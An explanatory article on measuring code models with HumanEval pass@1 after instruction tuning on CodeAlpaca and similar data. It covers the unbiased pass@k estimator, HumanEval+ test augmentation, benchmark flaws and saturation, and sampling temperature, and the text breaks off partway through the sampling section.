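# Measuring code models with pass@1 on HumanEval after fine-tuning on CodeAlpaca and similar instruction data

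## What are HumanEval and CodeAlpaca, and how are they used together?

HumanEval is a set of 164 short Python programming problems that OpenAI published in 2021 to measure how well language models write working code. CodeAlpaca is a set of about 20,000 coding instructions with answers, generated by OpenAI's language model text-davinci-003 and released in 2023 for training other models. Researchers often use the two in one experiment. They count how many HumanEval problems a model solves, train it further on CodeAlpaca or similar machine-written data, and count again. The usual score is pass@1, roughly the share of problems the model solves on its first attempt, so one problem changes the score by 0.61 percentage points.

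### Base models and instruction tuning

Developers first train a language model on a very large body of text to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one). The resulting base model can write code, since its training text includes a good deal of it, but it only continues the text it is given. It may respond to a request such as "write a function that sorts a list" with a second request, because lists of requests occur in the training text too. Yizhong Wang and colleagues saw this kind of behaviour in *Self-Instruct* (2022), where the original GPT-3 responded to most instructions with irrelevant or repetitive text and failed to stop.

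Instruction tuning is the standard remedy. The developer collects instructions paired with good answers and trains the base model a little further on them, so that an answer becomes the likely continuation of an instruction. In *Self-Instruct*, this training raised GPT-3's score on 119 language tasks, measured by word overlap with reference answers, from 6.8 to 39.9. GPT-3 had written the training pairs itself, so they are unlikely to have taught it many new facts. Much of the gain must have come from GPT-3 learning to respond with an answer, and to put it in the expected form.

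Full fine-tuning adjusts every weight in the model. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) freezes each original weight matrix and trains two thin matrices whose product is added to it. This leaves under 1% of the model trainable, according to *Evaluating Neural Decompilation of Dart AOT Binaries* (2026).

### What a HumanEval problem looks like

The problem HumanEval/4 shows the format. The prompt is the beginning of a Python file, starting with an import line and the signature `def mean_absolute_deviation(numbers: List[float]) -> float:`. The signature fixes the function's name and specifies that it takes a list of numbers and returns one number. The docstring, an English description inside the function, states the task (compute the mean absolute deviation of the list) and defines the term (the average distance between the elements and their mean). The prompt ends after the docstring, and the model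 has to write the function body. OpenAI's reference solution takes two lines, one to compute the mean and one to average the absolute differences from it.

The prompt does not include the tests, which are in a separate function, `check(candidate)`. This function takes the model's finished function and calls it on fixed inputs. One test calls it on `[1.0, 2.0, 3.0]` and checks that the result is within one millionth of 2/3. Another uses `[1.0, 2.0, 3.0, 4.0]`, for which the correct result is 1.0. If any test fails, the problem counts as unsolved. Hugging Face, which hosts a copy of the dataset, lists five fields per problem: an identifier, the prompt, the reference solution, the tests, and the name of the function to call.

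A base model can attempt HumanEval without any instruction tuning because each prompt is an unfinished function, and base models already complete code. This makes it possible to compare scores before and after fine-tuning. On a benchmark of conversational requests, the base model's score would often be close to zero for reasons unrelated to programming.

*Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) introduced HumanEval together with Codex, a family of GPT models that OpenAI had trained further on code from GitHub. Each problem has 7.7 tests on average. The paper compares some of the problems to simple interview questions for programmers, but the difficulty varies a lot. The probability that the 12-billion-parameter Codex succeeded in a single attempt was 0.9 for a function that adds one to every element of a list, but 0.17 for one that sums all odd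 elements in even positions. It was 0.005 for a function that undoes a simple cipher, which rotates characters within groups of three, even though the prompt contained the cipher's code.

OpenAI's researchers wrote all the problems by hand because Codex had been trained on code from 54 million public GitHub repositories, and GitHub already held solutions to problems from many sources. For instance, more than ten public repositories contained solutions to problems from the contest site Codeforces, which were part of APPS, another benchmark of the time. A model trained on those solutions could score well by recalling them. Chen and colleagues noted that writing problems by hand does not guarantee that they are new. The example above supports this, since plenty of people had computed a mean absolute deviation in Python before 2021. OpenAI then released the problems on GitHub, where later models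 could learn from them.

### How CodeAlpaca came about

CodeAlpaca derives from the method of *Self-Instruct*, in which a model writes new training tasks by imitating existing ones. The researchers started with a pool of 175 tasks that they and their labmates had written. At each step, they showed GPT-3 eight instructions from the pool, six human-written and two machine-written, and had it continue the list. GPT-3 then wrote inputs and outputs for each new instruction. A new instruction entered the pool only if its similarity to every instruction already there was below 0.7 on ROUGE-L, a measure of shared word sequences that runs from 0 to 1. Simple rules filtered out other problems, such as instructions that were too long or too short and outputs that repeated the input. The process repeated with the larger pool until there were about 52,000 instructions.

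This loop has no step for checking whether an answer is correct. When one of the researchers checked a random sample of 200, 92% of the instructions described a valid task, but only 58% of the outputs were correct and acceptable responses.

For *Alpaca* (2023), a team at Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM) reused the loop with the same 175 seed tasks but replaced GPT-3 with the stronger text-davinci-003. It then fine-tuned LLaMA-7B, a base model from Meta, on the resulting 52,000 examples. According to Ecosyste.ms' copy of the *Stanford Alpaca* README, the team also simplified the procedure by requesting 20 new tasks at a time, no longer treating classification tasks separately, and keeping only one worked instance per instruction. These changes brought the cost below $500. In Hugging Face's copy of the generation script, each request includes three example tasks, and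 the filters check only text, for example to discard instructions that begin with a punctuation mark.

CodeAlpaca is the same thing for programming. Chaudhary (2023), in the README of *Code Alpaca*, describes two changes to Stanford's pipeline: a prompt that asks for tasks in writing, editing and optimising code, and seed tasks that all concern code. According to Wei, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Magicoder*, there were only 21 seeds. The result was 20,000 examples for less than $200. (Wei and colleagues name ChatGPT as the model that wrote them. Chaudhary, who built the dataset, names text-davinci-003.)

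Each CodeAlpaca example has three fields. The `instruction` describes the task and is unique to that example. The `input`, which about 40% of examples have, holds any material the task needs. For instance, if the instruction is to change a database query so that it returns only distinct elements, the input is the query. The `output` is the model's answer. CodeAlpaca covers a broader range of coding tasks than HumanEval, and some of them are not in Python.

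No step in this process runs the generated code. The original loop filtered by wording, Stanford's version simplified it further, and Chaudhary's two changes affect only the tasks' subject matter. The generation prompt, parts of which appear in online notes called *Code Alpaca*, requires an "appropriate response" but doesn't mention tests. *SelfCodeAlign*, a later project on generating such data, identifies this lack of response validation as a general weakness of Self-Instruct. A model trained on CodeAlpaca therefore learns from answers of unknown quality, and any improvement on HumanEval, where every answer has to run, comes despite this.

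### The successors

Later datasets changed different parts of CodeAlpaca's method. For Evol-Instruct data, a model rewrites CodeAlpaca's tasks into harder ones using five heuristics; an open reproduction contains about 110,000 examples. In OSS-Instruct, introduced by Wei and colleagues, a model is given 1 to 15 lines of open-source code and writes a problem inspired by them, which yielded about 75,000 examples. Code-Feedback, from 2024, consists of multi-turn conversations in which a model revises its code in response to execution results and comments. OpenCodeInstruct, which Nvidia released in 2025, has about 5 million examples and includes unit tests and execution results with the answers.

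The argument for OSS-Instruct was that 21 seed tasks and five heuristics are a narrow base, and that whatever a model writes from them will reflect that model's biases. More variety did not prevent broken answers. *SemCoder* (2024) ran 43,100 Python solutions from the OSS-Instruct data and found that 26.9% would not execute, although the generation prompt had asked for correct and self-contained code. The share of faulty answers was presumably higher, since a program that executes can still be wrong. The rate in CodeAlpaca may differ, because its tasks are of another kind and come from an older model, but the figure gives an idea of how much broken code a dataset can contain when nobody runs it.

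### The experiment from start to finish

Researchers have scored models on HumanEval before and after further training since the benchmark was introduced. Chen and colleagues measured the largest Codex model at 28.8%, trained it further on correct standalone functions, and then measured it at 37.7%. Chaudhary released CodeAlpaca without any such measurement (the *Code Alpaca* README reads "Evals are still a todo"), so others had to test models trained on it with HumanEval.

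A typical run begins by testing the base model. The researcher gives it the 164 HumanEval prompts, usually with greedy decoding, where the model always picks the most likely next token and so produces one program per problem. Software called a harness cuts off each output where the function ends and runs it against the hidden tests. The harness should run the code in a sandbox, an isolated environment, because generated code can behave unpredictably. The first score is the fraction of the 164 problems solved.

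Chaudhary trained LLaMA-7B for three passes over the 20,000 examples, with a learning rate of 0.00002 and a limit of 512 tokens per example. The published command uses 256 examples per update, so the whole run updates the weights fewer than 240 times. That is far less training than a base model originally receives, but full fine-tuning still required eight large GPUs. According to Ecosyste.ms' copy of the Stanford README, fully fine-tuning a model of this size takes about 112 gigabytes of memory, while LoRA takes about 28. One large GPU can hold 28 gigabytes, which probably explains much of LoRA's popularity for such experiments.

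Finally, the researcher tests the tuned model on the same 164 problems, now often wrapped in the instruction template used in its training, and subtracts the original model's score from the tuned model's score.

Fine-tuning on instruction data can change pass@1 by a lot or very little. When Wei and colleagues trained CodeLlama-Python-7B, a 2023 code model from Meta, on their OSS-Instruct data, its pass@1 rose from 37.8% to 60.4%, or from 62 solved problems to 99. CodeCapybara, a project from the same period, trained LLaMA-7B on a mixture that included CodeAlpaca. In Ecosyste.ms' copy of the *CodeCapybara* README, full fine-tuning raises the score from 9.7% to 11.1%, while the LoRA version falls from 10.7% to 9.6%. The two starting scores come from separately packaged copies of LLaMA-7B and differ by 1 percentage point, which is most of the 1.4-point gain from full fine-tuning.

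The difference between a model's HumanEval scores before and after fine-tuning measures the effect of the training only if everything else stayed the same and the training data did not contain reworded versions of the test problems. Such overlap is a real possibility with machine-written instructions.

### Where HumanEval stands in 2026

HumanEval no longer separates strong models. *Understanding Chain-of-Thought Effectiveness in Code Generation* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 95.73%, leaving seven problems unsolved. Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder-480B scored 93.90%, which means it solved three fewer problems. The much older GPT-3.5-Turbo scored 68.29% on its own, but it matched GPT-5's 95.73% when given reasoning written by another model, DeepSeek-R1. On MHPP, a harder set of 210 hand-made problems, GPT-3.5-Turbo with that reasoning scored 49.05% and GPT-5 scored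 57.14%, so there was still a gap between them that HumanEval's problems could not show.

*Beyond Passing Tests* (Kadam, 2026), a review of 628 studies up to October 2026, describes function-level sets such as HumanEval as saturated. It counts HumanEval+, a version of the same 164 problems with many more tests, among the "legacy anchors" that serve only for comparison with earlier work. In Kadam's own measurements on HumanEval+, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored 96.40% and Gemma 4 31B, a far smaller open model from Google, scored 96.06%, a gap of less than one problem. On programming contests held after July 1, 2026, the closed models in the study, including Opus 5.5, solved 67 to 70% of the tasks, while the group of open models that includes Gemma solved 22 to 28%.

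Researchers still use HumanEval. Of the studies in Kadam's review, 85 report the plain version and 19 report the versions with extra tests. Using it is easier to justify in research on fine-tuning methods than in most other work, because that research tends to use small or old models that score far below the maximum. *Clustering-Based Balanced Sampling and Allocation with Data Parallelism for High-Performance Fine-Tuning* (September 2026) still tunes CodeLlama-Python-7B on the OSS-Instruct data, the same combination that Wei and colleagues tried in 2023. Fine-tuning can also lower the score of a model that starts higher. In *PriFT* (2026), ordinary fine-tuning lowered Qwen2.5-Coder-3B's score on HumanEval+ from 78.66% to 70.12%, while its score on MBPP+, a companion set of simple Python problems, rose by about three points.

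Many of these papers now keep the dataset fixed, vary the training method, and compare the tuned models with each other. *ProLand* (November 2026) proposes a new way of optimising LoRA's matrices and reports 60.98% on HumanEval for Qwen2.5-3B, against 54.88% with the standard optimiser AdamW, a difference of ten problems. *Are Parameter-Efficient Fine-tuning Methods Really Different?* (2026) trained models with six methods on the same 20,000 examples from CodeFeedback. All six raised the average score of its Llama model on HumanEval+ and MBPP+, but their ranking depended on the benchmark.

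## What does pass@1 measure, and what does passing the tests show?

Pass@1 is the probability that one program sampled from the model passes all of a problem's tests, averaged over the problems. It is the k = 1 case of pass@k, the probability that at least one of k sampled programs passes, averaged in the same way. The model samples a program by drawing each token at random according to the probabilities it assigns, so the same prompt can produce a correct program on one attempt and a wrong one on the next.

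### Estimating pass@k from samples

If each attempt at a problem succeeds independently with probability p, the chance that k attempts all fail is (1 − p)^k, so pass@k for that problem is 1 − (1 − p)^k. Since p is unknown, researchers estimate pass@k from programs the model has written. The simplest way is to draw k programs per problem and record whether any passes. This estimate is right on average but noisy, because each problem contributes only a 0 or a 1.

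Chen and colleagues reduced the noise by drawing more programs than they needed. They generated n = 200 programs per problem, counted the number c that passed, and computed

1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items out of a. The score is the average of this quantity over all problems.

C(n, k) counts every pick of k programs from the n, and C(n−c, k) counts the picks that contain only failures, so the fraction is the share of picks in which nothing passes. For example, if 2 out of 10 programs are correct and k is 5, 56 of the 252 picks contain only failures, and the estimate is 1 − 56/252, or 0.78. If there are fewer than k failures, every pick includes a correct program and the estimate is 1.

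The estimator is unbiased, meaning its average over many repetitions of the experiment equals the true value. Any pick of k programs consists of k independent attempts, so it contains only failures with probability (1 − p)^k. The fraction in the formula is the share of all picks that contain only failures. The picks overlap, so they are not independent of each other, but that doesn't affect the expected value of this share. The expected fraction is therefore (1 − p)^k, and subtracting it from 1 gives pass@k.

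The proof by Chen and colleagues gets there by algebra. The number of correct programs follows a binomial distribution, so c equals i with probability C(n, i) p^i (1−p)^(n−i). Multiplying the fraction by this probability and applying the identity C(n−i, k) · C(n, i) / C(n, k) = C(n−k, i) gives the expected fraction:

Σ C(n−k, i) p^i (1−p)^(n−i) = (1−p)^k · Σ C(n−k, i) p^i (1−p)^(n−k−i)

Both sums run from i = 0 to n−k. The sum on the right adds up all the probabilities of a binomial distribution with n−k trials, so it equals 1, which leaves (1−p)^k.

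At k = 1, C(n−c, 1) is n − c and C(n, 1) is n, so the pass@1 estimate for a problem is 1 − (n−c)/n = c/n, or the share of sampled programs that pass.

For k > 1, estimating pass@k as 1 − (1 − c/n)^k, with c/n as the estimate of p, gives values that are too low on average. If a problem has p = 0.5, its true pass@2 is 0.75. When we draw two programs to estimate it, both fail a quarter of the time, exactly one passes half the time, and both pass a quarter of the time. The formula above gives 0, 0.75 and 1 in these cases, which averages 0.625 over repeated draws. The unbiased estimator gives 0, 1 and 1, which averages 0.75.

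The shortcut is biased because it is equivalent to drawing k programs from the pool with replacement. It can draw the same failed program twice, whereas a second real attempt would have been a new chance to succeed. Because (1 − x)^k is a convex function of x when k is above 1, overestimates and underestimates of p don't cancel out. Chen and colleagues found that the gap does not fully close even when n is more than five times k. A lab that used the shortcut could therefore raise its pass@k by drawing more samples from the same model.

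### Pass@1 is an average of reliability

The three HumanEval problems described earlier show how pass@1 and pass@k differ. The 12-billion-parameter Codex had single-attempt success rates of 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005 on them. For each k, the table gives the average of 1 − (1 − p)^k over the three problems, where p is the single-attempt success rate.

| Problem | pass@1 | pass@10 | pass@100 |
|---|---|---|---|
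| Add one to every element of a list | 0.900 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Sum the odd elements in even positions | 0.170 | 0.845 | 1.000 |
| Undo the cipher | 0.005 | 0.049 | 0.394 |
| Mean | 35.8% | 63.1% | 79.8% |

Pass@1 is the average of the model's success rates on the individual problems. Here the model almost always solves the first problem, solves the second about one time in six, and solves the third one time in 200, for a pass@1 of 36%. It can solve all three, so the 36% is not the share of problems it is able to solve. A model that always solved the first problem and never solved the others would have a similar pass@1, 33.3%, but its pass@100 would also be 33.3%.

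Pass@10 must also be calculated for each problem before averaging. Putting the mean success rate of 0.358 into the formula for k = 10 gives 98.8%, far above the correct 63.1%, because it treats the cipher problem as if it were as easy as the average. A model's pass@10 therefore can't be calculated from its published pass@1.

On the full benchmark, too, most of the problems this Codex model failed on a typical attempt were ones it could solve within 100 attempts. Chen and colleagues measured its pass@1 at 28.8%, its pass@10 at 46.8% and its pass@100 at 72.3%.

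A large rise in pass@1 after fine-tuning can mean that the model has learned to solve problems that were previously out of reach, or that it has become more reliable on problems it could already solve. Suppose that training raised the success rate on the second problem from 0.17 to 0.9 and changed nothing else. Mean pass@1 would rise from 35.8% to 60.2%, while pass@100 would stay at 79.8%. Measuring pass@k at a large k therefore helps distinguish the two cases. When Chen and colleagues trained Codex further on correct standalone functions, pass@1 rose by 6.5 percentage points on average across model sizes and pass@100 by 15.1, so the training did more than make existing successes more frequent.

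Pass@1 is a better guide to ordinary use than pass@100. Pass@100 counts a problem as solved if any of 100 sampled programs passes the tests, but a user who asks for a function usually has no tests with which to find that program. When Chen and colleagues drew 100 samples per problem from the further-trained Codex, at least one passed for 77.5% of the problems. When they instead chose the sample with the highest average log-probability per token, it passed for 44.5%. A single sample passed for 37.7%.

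With greedy decoding, which many fine-tuning papers use, each problem contributes 0 or 1, and pass@1 is the number of solved problems divided by 164. *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation* (Jadhav, La Placa and colleagues, 2026) describes its greedy pass@1 as the result of a single deterministic sample per problem. The solved problems are still not a list of what the model can do, because a problem that it would solve in 40% of random attempts may count as either solved or unsolved. Greedy and sampled scores can differ a lot, and sampled scores also depend on the temperature, which controls how random the sampling is.

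### Why tests replaced text similarity

Before HumanEval, researchers mostly scored generated code by comparing its text with a reference solution. A common measure was BLEU, which comes from machine translation and counts the short word sequences that two texts share. But a program can behave very differently from the reference despite having similar text, or identically despite having different text.

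One HumanEval problem asks whether a number is the sum of exactly four positive even numbers. The reference solution returns `n >= 8 and n % 2 == 0`. CodeGen-16B wrote `n <= 8 and n % 2 == 0`, according to *Towards Understanding the Characteristics of Code Generation Errors* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2024). The two differ by one character, so any measure of text similarity would give the model's answer a nearly perfect score, but the answer is wrong for every positive even number except 8. A correct program that built the sum in a loop would get a lower score because it would share much less text with the reference.

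To check whether this happens often enough to matter, Chen and colleagues compared the BLEU scores of Codex's correct and wrong HumanEval programs, computed against the reference solutions. For the four randomly chosen problems they plotted, the two distributions overlapped substantially, and wrong programs often scored higher than correct ones. They concluded that a better BLEU score may not indicate a higher rate of correct programs. They also argued that programmers themselves use tests to judge code. In test-driven development, a programmer turns the requirements into tests before writing the program and counts it as finished when it passes them.

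Checking only that a program runs would miss many incorrect programs. Wang, Zhou and colleagues studied 557 wrong HumanEval solutions from six models and found that most compiled and ran without an error but returned the wrong result.

### Wrong programs that pass

A pass shows only that a program returned the expected results on the inputs someone chose to test. HumanEval has fewer than ten test inputs for most problems, and some wrong programs pass.

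HumanEval/58 requires a function that returns the sorted unique elements that two lists have in common. ChatGPT wrote a program that sorts the common elements correctly but then returns `list(set(common_elements))`. A Python set has no guaranteed order, so this conversion can undo the sorting. On the original test with the lists `[5,3,2,8]` and `[3,2]`, the program still correctly returns `[2,3]`. But if both lists are `[6,8,1]`, it returns `[8,1,6]` instead of `[1,6,8]`.

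The original tests miss this because of how Python stores small sets. The standard implementation puts an integer into one of eight slots according to its remainder after division by 8, and reads the slots in order. So 2 and 3 happen to come out in sorted order, but 8 has remainder 0 and comes out before 1.

Wang, Zhou and colleagues found another example in a function that converts a number to a different base. GPT-3.5's version builds the digits in a loop that runs while the number is above zero. For an input of 0, the loop never starts, so the function returns an empty string instead of "0". HumanEval has no test with the input 0.

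### How EvalPlus built HumanEval+

The ChatGPT program for HumanEval/58 comes from *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* by Liu, Xia and colleagues (2023). They built EvalPlus, a tool to find such programs automatically, and used it to turn HumanEval into HumanEval+.

EvalPlus first shows ChatGPT a problem's reference solution and some existing test inputs, and asks for difficult or unusual new inputs. This gives about 30 starting inputs per problem. Asking ChatGPT for thousands more would be slow and expensive, so EvalPlus makes small random changes to the inputs it has. It raises or lowers a number by 1, removes or repeats part of a string, and inserts, removes or alters elements of a list. Each valid new input joins the pool and can be changed again. The target was about 1,000 further inputs per problem.

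Some random inputs, such as a negative length, make no sense for a given function. For 83 of the problems, Liu and colleagues wrote conditions that inputs must satisfy, such as n being positive, and EvalPlus discards any input that violates them. It then runs the reference solution on each remaining input to get the correct result. A model's program passes if it returns the same results as the reference on every input, with a small tolerance for decimal numbers.

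HumanEval+ has 764.1 tests per problem on average, about 80 times as many as the original. (By this count HumanEval has 9.6, compared with the 7.7 that Chen and colleagues give. Four problems check the model's function against random inputs in a loop, and Liu and colleagues count each of those inputs as a test.)

HumanEval+ also changed the time limit. The original harness allowed three seconds for all of a problem's tests together. HumanEval+ limits each test to four times the reference solution's running time or 200 milliseconds, whichever is longer. Some programs in the study failed because they were too slow, for instance because they computed a Fibonacci-like sequence recursively, as the slides by Liu and colleagues show. A lower score on HumanEval+ therefore mostly reflects wrong results, but also partly slow code.

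### How far the scores moved

Liu and colleagues tested 26 models, and almost all of their scores fell on the extended tests. The table shows greedy pass@1 for some of the models. The last column gives the number of programs, calculated from the percentages, that passed the original tests but failed the extended ones.

| Model | HumanEval | HumanEval+ | Problems lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 88.4% | 76.2% | 20 |
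| ChatGPT | 73.2% | 63.4% | 16 |
| WizardCoder-CodeLlama-34B | 73.2% | 64.6% | 14 |
| Phind-CodeLlama-34B | 71.3% | 67.1% | 7 |
| CodeLlama-34B | 51.8% | 42.7% | 15 |
| StarCoder-15B | 34.1% | 29.3% | 8 |

The largest fall in greedy pass@1 that the paper mentions, 23.1%, is a relative figure. It is for InCoder-6.7B, which went from 26 solved problems to 20, a fall of 3.7 percentage points. GPT-4 had the largest fall in percentage points, at 12.2. The average pass rate fell on 156 of the benchmark's 164 problems, according to the slides by Liu and colleagues.

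The extra tests rejected far more programs than manual review did. Wang, Zhou and colleagues checked the passing programs of six models by hand and found 19 that were wrong. In the EvalPlus study, the extended tests rejected about 60 passing programs from the same six models. The versions of the commercial models may have differed between the studies, and some of the 60 programs were probably slow rather than wrong, but the size of the gap suggests that human reviewers missed many faults.

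The choice of test inputs mattered more than their number. Liu and colleagues also made a reduced version with about 16 tests per problem, selected partly because they had exposed wrong programs by other models. GPT-4 scored 78.0% on it, close to the 76.2% on the full set. When they selected tests only to run every branch of the reference solution at least once, GPT-4 scored 86.0%. A test suite can execute all the code in the reference solution and still miss most of the mistakes that models make.

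The rankings changed as well. ChatGPT was level with WizardCoder and ahead of Phind-CodeLlama on HumanEval, but behind both on HumanEval+. WizardCoder's lead over ChatGPT is only two problems, however. Two other reversals that the paper highlights, between small models such as SantaCoder and InCoder, rest on a lead of one problem. Gaps of that size may well be due to chance. Phind-CodeLlama moved further, from three problems behind ChatGPT to six ahead.

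For two fine-tuned models in the table, the original HumanEval tests inflated the scores but did not exaggerate the improvement from fine-tuning. WizardCoder and Phind-CodeLlama are both instruction-tuned versions of CodeLlama-34B, though the comparison is rough because they may have started from slightly different variants. WizardCoder scores 21.4 points above CodeLlama on HumanEval and 21.9 points above it on HumanEval+. For Phind-CodeLlama, the difference grows from 19.5 to 24.4 points. This pattern may not hold for other training data, which is a good reason to report both scores.

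### A model trained on CodeAlpaca

In *How Do Your Code LLMs Perform?*, Wang, He and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Llama-3-8B, a base model from Meta, on CodeAlpaca's 20,000 examples and tested it with greedy decoding. It scored 30.5% on HumanEval, passing 50 problems, and 25.6% on HumanEval+, passing 42.

Eight of the 50 programs that passed the original tests, or about one in six, failed the extended ones. When the same base model was trained on the OSS-Instruct data, seven of 89 failed. The difference might be related to the unchecked answers in CodeAlpaca, but the OSS-Instruct data also contains plenty of broken code, and counts of seven and eight are too small to support much of a conclusion. The eight failures do show that a HumanEval score of 30.5% overstates how many problems the CodeAlpaca model solved correctly.

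### Faults in HumanEval's own solutions and prompts

Because EvalPlus takes its expected results from the reference solutions, Liu and colleagues had to make sure those were correct. They rewrote all of them, compared the new versions with OpenAI's originals, and found 18 defects, affecting 11% of the problems. Ten solutions had wrong logic, five failed on unusual inputs such as an empty list, and three were too slow for reasonably sized inputs.

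The original reference solution to HumanEval/124, a date-validation problem, has one of the logic errors. It is meant to reject days below 1 or above 30 in 30-day months, but the condition is written as `month in [4,6,9,11] and day < 1 or day > 30`. Python evaluates `and` before `or`, so without brackets the condition rejects any day above 30 in any month, including 31 December 1999. None of the original tests includes a valid date on the 31st, so the faulty solution passes.

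These faults affected HumanEval scores less than one might expect, because HumanEval mostly compares a program's results with fixed expected values. A correct date function therefore still passes despite the faulty reference. The faults are mainly further evidence of how little the tests check, since OpenAI's own wrong solutions passed them. They would have mattered a great deal in HumanEval+, where correct programs would have failed when compared with a wrong reference.

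HumanEval+ has also needed corrections. The EvalPlus release notes list fixes to reference solutions, input conditions and test inputs over several versions, and HumanEval/32 appears in three of those versions. The notes give no estimate of the effect on HumanEval+ scores. For the companion benchmark MBPP+, the notes give a predicted increase in pass@1 of about 4 percentage points from removing 21 broken problems. Researchers should therefore use the same version to test a model before and after fine-tuning, and be careful when comparing their results with scores from older papers.

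A reasonable program can fail because the prompt is unclear or contains errors. Liu and colleagues point out that docstrings often don't specify which inputs a function has to handle, or what it should do with an invalid one. A model may choose a sensible interpretation and still fail the tests. Siddiq, Dristi and colleagues (2024), in *The Fault in our Stars*, examined prompts from nine benchmarks, including HumanEval, and found spelling and grammar mistakes, unclear sentences and non-standard formatting. They corrected the HumanEval prompts and ran five models on both versions. The corrections could improve the results for Python, but made no significant difference for a Java version of the benchmark.

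### Newer models and newer benchmarks

The models in the EvalPlus study date from 2023 or earlier. The strongest current models solve nearly all the problems even with the extended tests, as Kadam's measurements showed. *Specification Grounding Drives Test Effectiveness for LLM Code* (2026) examined the remaining mistakes by testing five models, including GPT-5.3-codex and three Claude models, on 24 HumanEval problems with the EvalPlus tests. Between 3% and 12% of the frontier models' first attempts had a bug.

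These were mostly ordinary logic errors rather than the neglected edge cases that EvalPlus was built to find. For example, HumanEval/107 asks for a count of palindromes from 1 up to and including n, and one faulty program looped over `range(1,n)`, which in Python stops at n − 1. Almost any test of the function would catch this. The gap between HumanEval and HumanEval+ therefore matters mainly for the small or older models that researchers use in fine-tuning experiments.

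Inadequate tests are also a problem in SWE-bench Verified, a newer benchmark in which models fix real issues in existing software projects. *SWE-Proof* (2026) searched for inputs on which a model's fix behaved differently from the official one, and rejected 26.8% of the fixes that had passed every test. When the models worked from a formal specification, a mathematical description of what the code must do, the fixes that passed the tests were almost always proved to meet it in a machine-checked proof as well. Such a proof rules out a counterexample on any input, which no number of tests can do. HumanEval+ makes a wrong program less likely to pass, but 764 tests still cover only a sample of the possible inputs.

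### What more tests cannot repair

HumanEval+ uses the same 164 problems as HumanEval, and most of them are easy. In *PythonSaga*, Yadav, Beniwal and Singh (2024) asked five computer science postgraduates with competitive programming experience to rate the difficulty of each one. By majority vote, 84.8% were easy, 14.6% were medium and one problem (0.6%) was hard.

HumanEval also covers a narrow range of topics. The annotators labeled each problem with the one programming concept, from a list of 38, that was most important for solving it. Five basic concepts covered 72.1% of HumanEval: mathematics, control flow, basic data structures, variables and data types, and built-in functions. Fourteen concepts, including trees, graphs, linked lists and object-oriented programming, did not appear in either HumanEval or MBPP. Fine-tuning could make a model much better or worse at any of these without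 visibly changing its HumanEval score.

Yadav and colleagues wrote a set of 185 problems that covers the concepts more evenly, and GPT-4 scored only 12.4% on it. This score probably exaggerates the effect of difficulty, because they also rewrote each problem as an everyday story. The websites the problems came from rated a fifth of them easy, so a model as strong as GPT-4 should have done better if difficulty were the only obstacle. The ratings of HumanEval itself don't depend on this result.

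Extra tests are no help against contamination either, which is the presence of test problems in a model's training data. A model that has memorised a correct solution will pass 764 tests as easily as eight. Kadam considers HumanEval+ likely to be contaminated for this reason: the problems have been public since 2021, whatever tests people attach to them. (The exception is a model that has memorised one of OpenAI's faulty solutions. It would pass on HumanEval and fail on HumanEval+.)

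### What pass@1 leaves out

Even a perfect set of tests would show only that a program returns the right results, not that its code is secure, fast or easy to read. Kadam collects evidence that correct code often lacks these qualities. In one early study, about 40% of 1,689 programs that GitHub Copilot wrote for security-sensitive tasks were vulnerable. On BaxBench, a benchmark of web back ends, exploits succeeded against around half of the programs that worked correctly. Another study found style or maintainability problems in 1,930 of 4,066 ChatGPT solutions. On an efficiency benchmark, GPT-4's code took 3.12 times as long to run as human-written solutions.

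Several of these figures come from old models, and some of the gaps have narrowed. In Kadam's own tests of thirteen current models, security and maintainability improved with general capability, while efficiency did not. But on a benchmark of changes to real repositories, frontier agents still wrote working but insecure code on about four in ten tasks.

HumanEval is poorly suited to finding security flaws because its functions are a few lines long and don't handle passwords, databases or network requests. Speed affects the score only if a program exceeds the time limit, and readability doesn't affect it at all. Researchers need separate measurements for these properties, such as EvalPerf, a set of performance tests that EvalPlus added in 2024. Only 70 of the 628 studies in Kadam's review measured any quality other than the one they were trying to improve. Nobody checked CodeAlpaca's answers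 for correctness or security, and a higher pass@1 after fine-tuning on them is no evidence about the security, speed or readability of the model's code.

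## How do temperature and other sampling settings change the score?

The decoding method, the rule for picking each token from a model's probabilities, can change a HumanEval score by as much as successful fine-tuning does.

### Temperature and top-p

The model first computes a number, called a logit, for each token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. With temperature T, the probability of token i is

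p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

where z_i is the token's logit and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Suppose there are only three tokens, with logits 2, 1 and 0. At T = 0.8, dividing the logits by T gives 2.5, 1.25 and 0. Their exponentials are 12.18, 3.49 and 1, which add up to 16.67, so the first token has a probability of 12.18/16.67, or 73.1%.

| Logit | T = 1 | T = 0.8 | T = 0.2 |
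|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 66.5% | 73.1% | 99.3% |
| 1 | 24.5% | 20.9% | 0.7% |
| 0 | 9.0% | 6.0% | 0.005% |

A temperature of 1 leaves the model's probabilities unchanged. Lower temperatures shift probability toward the most likely tokens and higher ones spread it more evenly, but the tokens' ranking stays the same. As the temperature approaches 0, the top token's probability approaches 1, so sampling approaches greedy decoding. Dividing by a temperature of 0 is undefined, so software uses greedy decoding at that setting.

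Top-p sampling removes unlikely tokens altogether. It keeps the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p, rescales them to sum to 1, and samples from those. In the example at T = 1, a top-p of 0.9 keeps the first two tokens, which together have 91.0%, and their probabilities become 73.1% and 26.9%. The two settings interact. With a top-p of 0.95, all three tokens survive at T = 1 and T = 0.8, but at T = 0.2 only the first one does, and sampling becomes greedy at that step. (This assumes that the software applies the temperature first, as most does.)

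The cut matters more in a real vocabulary, which can have 150,000 tokens. If each had a probability of one in ten million, together they would account for 1.5% of the probability, enough for a stray token about once every 67 steps. Top-k, a related setting, keeps a fixed number of tokens instead.

### How small risks add up

One bad token can break a program. Suppose a function takes 50 tokens, and at each step the model has a 99% chance of picking a token that keeps the program correct. The chance that all 50 tokens do so is 0.99^50, or 61%. If the chance per token is 99.9%, the chance for the whole function is 95%.

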